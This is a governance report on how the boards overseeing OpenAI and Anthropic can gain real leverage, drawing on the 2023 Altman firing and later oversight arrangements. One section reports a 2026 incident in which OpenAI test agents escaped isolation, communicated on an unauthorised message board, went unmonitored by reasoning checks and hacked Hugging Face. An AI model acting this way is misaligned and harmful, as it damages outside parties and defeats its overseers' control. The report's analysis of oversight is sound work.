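# Measures to give mission-guarding boards of AI companies practical leverage of their own

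## What a mission-guarding board is and what OpenAI's lacked in 2023

In this report, a "mission-guarding board" is a board or body of trustees that has some control over an AI company and a legal duty to a stated public purpose. A few of the companies building the most advanced artificial intelligence have one. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, it is the board of directors of a nonprofit. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, it is a body of trustees called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. These boards are meant to let people with no money at stake overrule a profitable decision that endangers the public.

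In November 2023, OpenAI's directors used their legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days they took him back, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. Lawyers, researchers, state officials and the companies themselves have since proposed or adopted measures to keep a mission-guarding board from backing down again. Some would give directors better information, or staff, money and lawyers of their own. Others would protect directors' seats, let them block the release of a model, put assets outside managers' control, or settle in advance who takes over if the chief executive is dismissed and what staff and partners will do. It is hard to say whether any of these measures can work at a company that relies on other people's money, computers and talent. The answer depends a good deal on what went wrong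 in 2023.

### How a nonprofit or a trust can control a company

Control of a company depends mostly on who picks its directors. Directors hire and dismiss the chief executive and approve the largest transactions, while managers run the business day to day. In an ordinary corporation the shareholders elect the directors, but company law does not require the shareholder with the votes to want a profit, so a nonprofit can hold the voting shares. If the business is a partnership, the nonprofit can own the general partner, the one partner with the right to run it. A trust can hold a special class of shares that carries votes for directors but almost no claim on earnings. In each case investors can supply most of the money and collect most of the return without gaining the power to choose who is in charge.

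Directors have fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act for someone else's benefit. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and decide with reasonable diligence. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the interests they serve ahead of their own. Those interests depend on the type of organization. Directors of an ordinary corporation serve the company and its shareholders. Directors of a nonprofit serve its charitable purpose, and the state attorney general is the main enforcer of their duties because a charity has no shareholders to sue them. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), which is a for-profit company, must weigh a stated public benefit along with shareholders' financial interests.

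So a nonprofit director who believes that the chief executive is endangering the mission may act on that belief even if investors lose everything. But the duty only gives the director an aim, not a means of achieving it. Formal control is the set of powers that law or contract gives a board, such as appointing directors or vetoing a release. Practical leverage is the ability to use one of those powers and have the decision hold when staff, managers, investors or partners resist. A board can have formal control without practical leverage because of commercial dependence, which is the company's reliance on outsiders for capital, computing power, customers or talent that it cannot quickly replace.

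Most boards seldom notice the gap between their formal powers and their practical leverage, because when they dismiss a chief executive, they usually do it for the sake of the share price, which investors and employees also care about. A mission-guarding board most needs its powers when investors and employees stand to lose money if it uses them.

### OpenAI from 2019 to 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, benefits all of humanity. By 2017 its founders had concluded that donations would not be enough to achieve this. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026) recounts later testimony by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and then chief scientist, that they realised they would "need a big computer" and began to discuss for-profit alternatives. Elon Musk, another co-founder, insisted on control and a majority of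 the economic interest. The others refused, and Musk left the board in early 2018.

In March 2019 the nonprofit set up a "capped-profit" company beneath itself. Investors and employees could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, 100 times in the first round, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). The nonprofit's board controlled the new company through OpenAI GP LLC, which the nonprofit wholly owned, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's duty to its charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". The company's later operating agreement,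 quoted by the campaign group Not For Private Gain, also gave the mission precedence over any obligation to make a profit.

The board's powers were very strong on paper. But four months after creating the capped-profit company, OpenAI took $1 billion from Microsoft on terms that began to limit the nonprofit's freedom. The technology news site GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from the later lawsuit, found a June 2019 memo giving investors approval rights over "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure, mergers and dissolution. Votes were weighted by money contributed, and Microsoft had contributed 85%, which gave it an effective veto. Microsoft also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and took a licence to the technology. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, was unimpressed by the profit cap, writing in an internal email that it was larger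 than 90% of public companies.

Microsoft had committed a total of $13 billion to OpenAI by 2023, and OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft shaped its daily work. Mira Murati, who ran applied AI and partnerships in 2022 and later became chief technology officer, wrote in her notes that the goal people cited most that year was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told her that reaching it mattered for Microsoft's next investment.

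### The evidence from *Musk v. Altman*

Press accounts from the time relied on unnamed sources. Musk's 2024 lawsuit, which accused Altman and others of abandoning the nonprofit mission, produced much better evidence. The trial, held in Oakland in spring 2026, put text messages, depositions and live testimony on the record.

Musk lost his suit against OpenAI on 18 May 2026, when a nine-person advisory jury found after two hours that he had sued too late and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jurors answered only the questions about the deadline, not those about the allegations themselves (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality*, 2026). Musk announced an appeal. The judge suggested it would be difficult, because the timing was a question of fact and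 substantial evidence supported the jury's answer (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026).

The verdict therefore does not settle whether OpenAI betrayed its charity or who was right in November 2023. Nearly every witness had a stake in how the events were told, and Musk's side had selected the exhibits that GeekWire read. Dated messages are harder to dispute than testimony, and they show errors in the early accounts in several places.

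### The days from 17 to 22 November

The board had six members that autumn: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president; Sutskever; Helen Toner of Georgetown University; the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. At the request of the independent directors, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. He sent it by disappearing email and kept it from Altman. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he feared that if Altman learned of the discussions "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

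The four directors signed Altman's dismissal on Thursday 16 November, a day before it became public, and named Murati interim chief executive, as Field reported in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (2026). They told Murati that night.

On Friday the 17th, Murati called Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, about 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. The board announced its decision publicly at noon Pacific time. Its only stated reason was that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered the directors in their responsibilities (OpenAI, 2023), and it gave no example. The board also announced that Brockman would lose the chairmanship but keep his job. Brockman and the head of research, Jakub Pachocki, resigned within hours.

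The text messages show that Microsoft was already working on its offer to hire OpenAI's staff on Saturday, a day before newspapers dated the offer. Nadella wrote to Altman at 7:42 that morning that he had "one idea". By 8:25 that evening Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and top lawyer, had the papers ready for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., to file when the state office opened on Monday. OpenAI's staff therefore had somewhere to go about 32 hours after the dismissal, while the directors were still in talks. Nadella later confirmed that Microsoft had estimated that absorbing the team would cost roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested shares.

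On Sunday the 19th the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, and Nadella made the hiring offer public. Meanwhile, Murati exchanged 78 text messages with Altman about a return. She reported that the directors "don't care if everyone quits".

By the end of Monday, November 20, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees, or 97%, had signed a letter to the board, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Murati signed first, and Sutskever also signed. The signatories said they might leave for Microsoft unless every director resigned, two new lead independent directors were appointed, and Altman and Brockman were reinstated. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* printed the letter, which said Microsoft "has assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees".

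Investors also put pressure on the board. Thrive Capital led an effort to bring Altman back, other venture funds looked into suing the board, and the early backer Vinod Khosla called on Shear to quit. Customers were contacting two rivals, Anthropic and Cohere, as a precaution, and Salesforce's chief executive offered to match the salary of any OpenAI researcher who sent in a CV. By one account, the directors were still willing at that point to find out whether employees would really leave.

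By Tuesday the directors were negotiating over their successors, and Microsoft was too, less visibly. Altman texted its executives for their views on candidates, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, answered one name with a "strong, strong no". GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* revealed from an unredacted copy of the thread that the name was Diane Greene, a former head of Google Cloud. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had objected to Greene and one other candidate over their ties to competitors. He added that the board could have ignored his suggestions and that Altman had started the discussion. That may be true, but Microsoft was still screening the people who would guard the mission, even though it had no seat on the board.

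OpenAI announced the settlement late that night, when it was already 22 November on the east coast. Altman returned as chief executive but did not regain his board seat until 2024. D'Angelo stayed on as a director, Bret Taylor became chair, and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers took the third seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left. The new board gave Microsoft a non-voting observer and promised an independent review, which the law firm WilmerHale conducted. In *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, Altman and Taylor told staff that the company had not lost a single employee or customer.

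### What the directors did not have

The board kept its formal control throughout. Investors had no vote on its members, and no court intervened. The four directors who had fired Sam Altman reversed their decision, and three of them gave up their seats, because they had no way left to enforce it. Sutskever testified that he reversed his position because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and he called the reversal "a Hail Mary".

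Poor information was the oldest of their problems. Toner and McCauley had learned of ChatGPT's launch a year earlier from screenshots on Twitter. Toner testified that this did not surprise her, since "I was used to the board not being very informed about things" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). Altman answered that the launch was a research preview of existing technology and that the board had discussed a chat product for months. Secondhand information also weakened the case against Altman. Most or all of Sutskever's screenshots came from Murati, and he had not checked with other executives whether her account of their views was accurate. He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". The proposed remedy is to give boards a right of direct access to documents and employees. The ChatGPT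 episode is also the clearest argument for a power to block releases, though that power is of little use to directors who learn of a release afterwards.

The directors also appear to have had no staff to do the checking. They had Sutskever investigate, though he was a director, a witness and a subordinate of Altman, the man under investigation. He thought the process "was rushed" and attributed this to the directors' inexperience in board matters. The remedy would be a budget and a few employees who report to the directors.

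Microsoft's legal response was far stronger than the board's. Smith's team set up a company in a day and a half, while OpenAI's directors had given one sentence of public reasons and had no prepared reply to their staff or to the investors talking about lawsuits. That weakness is the reason for proposals to give boards lawyers who answer only to them and who have done their work before a crisis. The episode also explains the interest in succession plans, which settle in advance who will lead the company if the chief executive goes. OpenAI's board went through two interim chiefs in three days, and the first of them headed the list of signatures against it.

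The directors also explained less than they could have. Their concerns included Altman's accounts of safety processes and of his stake in OpenAI's startup fund. Nadella testified that he never got a specific reason and called the board's handling "amateur city". Murati said the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". A fuller statement might have kept some employees from signing the letter, but it might not have saved the decision. Murati and Sutskever both signed, even though the directors had walked Murati through their reasons and Sutskever had written many of them down. No measure supplies an explanation by itself, but a lawyer can clear one beforehand and a succession plan can include it.

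The board's biggest weakness was probably that the things of value could leave. The know-how was in employees' heads, and many employees were also waiting to sell shares at a high price. Microsoft ran the computers and held a licence to use and sell the technology. Shivon Zilis, a former director, recalled Nadella describing Microsoft as "below them, above them, around them", and called the remark terrifying.

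This undermined even the board's last resort, which was to let the company collapse. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but did not think this was such a case. Her position is not absurd for a nonprofit with a safety mission, provided that the company's collapse also stops the work. Here the work would have moved to Microsoft, which had no mission-guarding board.

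At least one signatory reasoned this way. According to a report that Sarkari Forms carried, Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed only because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. So the 97% figure did not reflect only loyalty to Altman. Two measures address this weakness. One is to keep intellectual property, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and computing power out of management's reach. The other is to make agreements with staff and partners before a crisis.

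Finally, the directors lacked secure seats. Their resignations were part of the deal that ended the dispute, so some proposals concern how long directors serve and who can remove them. One is the staggered board, in which directors' terms end in different years so that one vote cannot replace a majority.

### The two structures since

OpenAI planned in December 2024 to restructure. OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that its directors decided in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, to keep the nonprofit in control. The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation (PBC), OpenAI Group PBC, whose directors the Foundation appoints. The conditions of the restructuring are set out in the restructuring agreements, a memorandum with California's attorney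 general and a statement from Delaware's. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the Foundation's board, can require safety measures or halt a model release. A nonprofit-only director is a Foundation director who does not also sit on the board of the business. Not For Private Gain had objected beforehand that directors of a PBC would not have to put the mission ahead of investors, whereas the old operating agreement required this. OpenAI's commercial dependence has meanwhile grown. Microsoft held about 27% of the business after the restructuring, more than the Foundation, and OpenAI committed to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud.

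Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but no charity controls it. Instead, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of financially disinterested trustees, elects a majority of its directors. The trustees do not run the business or choose its chief executive. If they object to what management is doing, they have to work through the directors they elected, who must weigh shareholders' interests as well as the public benefit. The trustees are therefore one step further from a decision than OpenAI's directors were in 2023. They have not, at least in public, faced a crisis like the one at OpenAI that November. Anthropic also depends on large technology companies for capital and computing power.

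### A test for each measure

Suppose OpenAI's directors had a given measure in place on 16 November 2023, but 747 of 770 employees still signed the letter and Microsoft still opened its subsidiary. Would the result have been different?

The test is strict, and a little unfair to some of the measures, because it holds the behaviour of staff and Microsoft fixed, while good information or a candid public statement is partly meant to change how people behave. A measure that fails the test could still be worth having if it would have kept a few hundred people from signing or made Microsoft hesitate that weekend, though whether it would have done so is a separate and more speculative question. The result could also have been different even if Altman had returned, for example under a settlement in which the four directors kept their seats or Microsoft had no say over their replacements. Passing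 the test does not imply that the dismissal was wise, since any measure strong enough to protect a good decision would protect a bad one equally well.

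## Direct access to information

The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 relied heavily on secondhand evidence. Direct access to documents, employees and test results would have given them better ways to check it. Several forms of such access now exist at OpenAI and Anthropic, and a serious security incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 shows the extent of that access.

### How news reaches a board

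Most directors have other jobs. Before each meeting, managers send them a packet of papers, and at the meeting executives present the papers and answer questions. A safety problem gets into the packet only if an engineer notices it and thinks it worth reporting, a manager passes it on, an executive judges it serious enough for the board, and the chief executive makes room for it on the agenda. Any of them can drop or soften the news without lying. A busy manager, for example, may believe that the problem is fixed. The chief executive has the most influence over what directors hear, and is also the person they most need to supervise.

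OpenAI's board had trouble getting information from management well before it dismissed Sam Altman. Two directors, for example, learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Even if the launch was as minor as Altman later suggested, management alone decided that the board did not need to know about it.

Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), describes two more cases from around the same time. Altman told the board that a joint safety panel of OpenAI and Microsoft had approved three new features of GPT-4, OpenAI's next model. Toner asked for a document proving this and found that the panel had approved only one. Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. The independent directors heard about the test only because an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting, during which no executive had mentioned it. Toner could not have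 asked about the test as she had about the approvals, because she did not know it had happened.

### Rights to inspect, observe and request

Section 220(d) of Delaware's General Corporation Law gives directors of the state's corporations, which include OpenAI and Anthropic, a strong right to examine the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to their job as directors. If the company refuses a director's request, the director can sue in the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, which can order the inspection without a full trial. The company then has to prove that the director's purpose is improper, whereas a shareholder who wants internal records generally has to prove that the purpose is proper. The court can attach conditions to the inspection, and access to privileged legal advice raises separate questions.

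OpenAI's directors therefore had a right of access in 2023, but it would not have helped them much that autumn. A director's request goes to the company, so the chief executive is likely to hear of it. The right covers records and does not oblige employees to talk. A contested case can take weeks even when the court moves quickly. As worded, the statute covers only the corporation on whose board the director sits, and OpenAI did most of its work in companies beneath the nonprofit.

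The last of these limits matters more since the restructuring, because a nonprofit-only director has no seat on the board of the business. The chair of the SSC, Carnegie Mellon machine learning professor Zico Kolter, is in that position by design. Paragraph 10 of the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI instead lets the chair attend every board and committee meeting of OpenAI Group PBC. The chair also receives all the information that its directors regularly get, plus anything else they get about the safety and security of AI. Delaware obtained a similar promise, which The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* quotes as "all director information regarding safety and security".

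An observer at board meetings learns things that board packets leave out, such as how hard an executive is pushing for a release date and which objections the other directors let drop. The right is also automatic, so Kolter does not have to justify each request. But what he receives depends on what managers give the business's board. If they don't tell that board about a failed test, paragraph 10 does not entitle him to hear about it. Only the chair has this right, so the other committee members depend on him or on their own board seats for information.

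Two other paragraphs of the memorandum could give the Foundation more access. Paragraph 9 confirms the committee's authority to oversee and review safety processes across the company, which would be hard to do without asking for documents. Paragraph 13 obliges the business to give the Foundation the employees, research access and AI models that it reasonably requires for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. That is stronger than a right to observe meetings, though nearly all of the directors who would decide also sit on the board of the business.

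Some evidence suggests that a board committee can get information or a delay by asking. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had twice formally requested a delay of a model. "Many other times," he said, it had asked for information or more data before a final review, and the wait had delayed the model. Kolter said the company had not pushed back. When the committee asked for more data, he did not have to persuade management to delay the model, because the review could not finish until the data arrived.

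Anthropic's trustees are not directors, so section 220(d) does not cover them. They instead have a contract with the company, which Morley, Berger and Simmerman, Anthropic's outside lawyers when it set up the trust, describe in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees may request any information or resources "reasonably appropriate" to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting confidential customer information or avoiding a clearly unreasonable expense that far exceeds the benefit to the trust. The trustees also get advance notice of certain key actions by Anthropic's board.

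The trustees can request much more than paragraph 10 promises Kolter, but they receive it only if they ask. The exception for expense looks narrow, since the cost must be clearly unreasonable. The exception for customer information may matter more, because evidence of how people misuse a model is often in customers' records. Managers make the first judgement on whether either exception applies. A trustee who is refused could turn to a director the trust elected, who does have the section 220(d) right, although confidentiality duties might limit what that director could share.

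### Auditors and employees

A board can receive some information without requesting it. Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company follows its own procedures. At many large companies, the head of internal audit reports to a board committee, which approves the annual audit plan and helps decide the head's pay and dismissal. Auditors following this plan can discover a missing safeguard even when nobody has complained. Most internal auditors know accounts and computer controls, but an AI company would also need some who understand how researchers train and test models.

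The memorandum with California requires OpenAI Group PBC to have an Audit & Risk Committee that consists only of independent directors. Kolter may attend its meetings, so an audit of safety procedures would reach him. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain could find no public confirmation of the committee's existence or membership.

Employees are the board's other source of information. In June 2024 current and former employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprinted. They asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, with regulators and with an independent expert body. OpenAI answered that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*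 (2024). But a hotline only helps a board if its reports reach the directors. If they stop with the company's lawyers or personnel managers, the board still depends on management to pass them on.

California has since made part of this compulsory. SB 53, a 2025 state law on the most advanced AI models, requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel for employees who work on catastrophic risks. The developer must share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding any officer or director accused in a report. At OpenAI, these are presumably the directors of the business, in which case Kolter should see the same reports under paragraph 10. The law does not mention trustees, so Anthropic's would have to use their contract to get the reports.

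### Evaluators inside the companies

A board can also learn from outsiders who test the company's models. In the older form of this testing, outsiders saw little besides the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes giving independent groups early versions of its models before release, starting with GPT-4, so that they could test for dangerous abilities using their own methods. Such tests can show what a model is able to do, but they reveal little about whether the company monitors it properly.

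METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, went further in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it study the AI agents they used internally. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR gave each company a private report, and the company approved which non-public facts could appear in the public one. METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

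For a separate review of an Anthropic risk report, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, read a draft of an internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). From such a statement, readers can learn whether the hidden material would have changed the verdict, which they could not judge themselves. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies supply access and free use of their models. It still depends on those companies because they can withdraw that access.

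In the autumn of 2026 both companies went beyond such reviews. Anthropic's "An update on independent evaluators" (October 2026) announced that six METR staff had access like that of employees, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's "Our first phase of embedded assessments" announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. These terms appear to leave management somewhat more control than Anthropic's agreement with METR does.

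The right to publish protects the public, but it may not inform the board in time. A company that can redact a report has to see it first, so managers will usually know the findings before anyone outside. It is not publicly clear whether either company's evaluators must report to the SSC or the trustees. If they need not, directors may first read the findings when journalists do. In the United States, bank examiners send their report to the bank's directors, who have to review it, and the examiners are backed by a regulator with the power to punish the bank. METR has no such power. A short clause naming the mission-guarding board as a recipient of every unredacted draft would bring the arrangement closer to the bank-examination model that Anthropic cites, with little added burden.

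### What the SSC knew about the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated environment during an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The incident was the first serious test of the information rights that OpenAI had accepted nine months earlier.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May, well before the break-in, an internal team saw disallowed internet access and an agent using an unauthorised message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff traced it to agents in the test and decided that the test could continue. On 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident after the agents' activity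 had crashed an internal service. The leaders who handled it did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. They repaired the service, and the tests resumed.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had got into its systems. OpenAI connected its own models to the attack on 20 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the software developer Willison (2026), draws on a talk by OpenAI to describe the discovery. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

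OpenAI disclosed its role the next day, in a statement that said it was "regularly briefing" the SSC on the new controls it had put on its research systems (OpenAI, 2026). The committee therefore knew by 21 July at the latest, about a day after management understood. Three days later a spokesperson said that the SSC was overseeing the company's review, as Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported. The news seems to have reached the committee quickly once management recognised a crisis.

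What the committee heard in May, June and early July is unknown. Not For Private Gain wrote in September that the public could not tell whether OpenAI had told the committee about the earlier failures. The same month, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked Altman in a letter when the SSC had learned of the breaches and what part it had played in the investigation.

Paragraph 10 gives Kolter a right to information that reaches the business's board. If the committee heard nothing before July, even the best access to executives' papers would not have changed that, because the late-May observation had not reached even the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July. An audit might have turned something up. OpenAI had software that read its models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but the software did not run on the tests in question. Anyone who compared a list of all tests with a list of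 monitored tests could have seen the gap.

A different warning did reach top executives. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a *New York Times* report based on internal messages. According to the report, two employees emailed the executives months before the incident to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The two employees said the company added no security measures. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a later letter in which House Democrats said OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings when it answered questions from Congress in August.

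These failures call for separate remedies. Nobody senior understood the observation from May, so a board could have learned of it only through an audit or an automatic alert. Executives did understand the emails, at least well enough to reject the request, so the board needed a channel from employees to directors that executives could not close. A quarterly report might have come too late for the May observation, which was made less than two months before the break-in, but it could well have been soon enough for the emails.

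The outside investigation also had a gap. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, when much of the attack took shape, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). But Senator Blumenthal's office pointed out that researchers later found traces of OpenAI's agents on another website over a period of weeks. A one-week investigation can explain an attack without showing whether the company had been ignoring a pattern. The SSC, which was overseeing the company's review, was in a good position to demand a longer period, but it is not public whether it did.

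### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident and that Korbak was METR's technical contact. The dismissals matter to a mission-guarding board because directors and evaluators both rely on employees like these to tell them where to look.

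OpenAI says the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It described a pattern of violations to Forlini and did not link the decision to METR or to the incident. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company also said that the misconduct went beyond work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader wrote that OpenAI did not dismiss people for raising concerns and that it strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations. OpenAI has not published details of what they did. Constantin relays a report that the company checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in chats with a researcher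 then at Redwood.

The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that a manager told him, with nothing in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He also wrote, "Talking to METR was my job." Balesni wrote that the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing its intellectual property and called the stated reasons a pretext. Wang's case concerned an executive's email account. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and she had asked it to remove that access. She also said that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it herself.

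In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a joint letter to the SSC and two other oversight groups, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". They wrote that Balesni had discussed his work with board members and senior executives, and had removed sensitive details before sharing material outside the company. They also mentioned a rumour, which OpenAI had never raised with them, about a leaked memo to the board. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, and to write down how employees may work with those auditors.

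Nobody outside the company can tell from this who is right. Some of the accounts may be compatible, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. OpenAI has good reason to enforce such rules, and it would probably give evaluators less access if it could not trust its own staff with secrets. The evidence that the dismissals have frightened other employees comes mainly from the three researchers, who have a stake in the matter. Still, it would be surprising if the dismissals had no effect. Colleagues know that OpenAI dismissed METR's main technical contact, but they do not know exactly what he did wrong. A cautious person would say less to evaluators, and perhaps to directors, even if the company had good grounds for dismissing him.

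OpenAI went ahead with its evaluator agreements in November, so the researchers' fear that it would use the dismissals to end that work has not come true. But the agreements do not determine how freely employees will talk. The SSC could help by reading the file on the dismissals and stating whether it is satisfied. A written rule that telling an SSC member about a safety concern never breaches confidentiality would also make it somewhat clearer what employees may say, at least to the board.

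### Knowing what to ask

Most of these rights share the weakness that Toner encountered with the India test. A director can demand a document only if something suggests that it exists. Kolter's committee asked for data before final reviews of models, so it knew when to ask and roughly what to ask about. The model that drove the Hugging Face attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so no release review would have prompted a question about it.

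A board can reduce this problem by deciding in advance which events managers must report to it. The list might include any unauthorized internet access by a model, any decision to continue a test after a security alert, and any written safety warning that an executive rejects. With such a list, the late-May observation, the alert of 27 June and the employees' emails would all have gone to the SSC before the break-in. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a test. The automatic alerts it described in August go to researchers and security engineers, who do need them first, but the description does not add the SSC as a recipient.

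Even with such a list, staff still have to recognise the event, and in May they saw it without understanding what it meant. A list that is too long would bury part-time directors in false alarms, and reading the reports takes staff and money.

Better information would probably not have changed the result in November 2023. If staff and Microsoft had reacted the same way, a fuller file on Altman would have given the directors more to say but no new way to keep the company running. Better information might have helped more a year earlier. If the directors had known about ChatGPT's launch or the India test beforehand, they could have asked the company to delay or to get a missing approval. Kolter's committee has since made requests on that scale, and he says the company agreed to them.

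## Staff and money of the board's own

A warning only helps directors who have time to read it and know enough to question it. After the Hugging Face incident, the SSC had to oversee the company's review of the actions of about 1,200 AI agents. According to Not For Private Gain, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack of more than 17,000 actions. All the committee's members are part-time directors. Kolter, its chair, is a professor. According to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who joined in September 2026, has kept a post as a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

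People with other jobs cannot do a review of that size themselves. They need analysts, and it matters a good deal who employs those analysts.

### Employees, borrowed staff and contractors

In an ordinary release review, management might send the committee a long file of test results that support releasing a new model. An analyst working for the committee would check whether the company ran the tests on the final version, ask the engineers which results worried them, rerun a few tests, and write the directors a short memo that includes the case against release.

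Much of the work would be more routine. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, commits the company to reviewing the document at least once a year. By September 2026 the framework was 17 months old, and Not For Private Gain pointed out that it did not reflect the SSC's place in the nonprofit. One full-time employee could have tracked the review dates and kept raising this with the directors.

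An analyst whose memo delays a launch will annoy the people running the launch. If those people also set the analyst's bonus, or decide whether the job exists next year, the analyst will probably write a gentler memo, perhaps without noticing. This is the reason to give the board the power to hire, pay and dismiss its analysts.

The simplest way for a board to get independent technical advice is to employ its own analysts. They can spend years learning how the company trains and tests models, and their promotion doesn't depend on the managers they check. But engineers have no particular reason to confide in them at first, and there are few suitable people to hire. People with these skills also move between AI companies, evaluators and governments, so a board's analyst might own shares in one AI company and hope to work for another. Of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October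 2026, Korbak had come from Anthropic, Balesni was a founding member of the evaluator Apollo Research, and Wang had led a team at the British government's AI institute, according to Korbak and colleagues. Their careers also show that capable researchers take jobs outside the big companies.

Staff on loan from the company know its systems and can start at once. OpenAI tried something similar in May 2024, when it put five employees on the first version of the SSC alongside Altman and other directors. They were the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. These employees were well placed to explain OpenAI's safeguards, but the committee's first task was to evaluate those safeguards, which were largely their own work. Three of the five also left their posts within six months. Aleksander Madry moved from preparedness to another job at OpenAI,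 and John Schulman and Lilian Weng left the company. OpenAI rebuilt the committee in September 2024 with only outside directors, which removed the conflict of interest but left no members who worked full time on OpenAI's safety.

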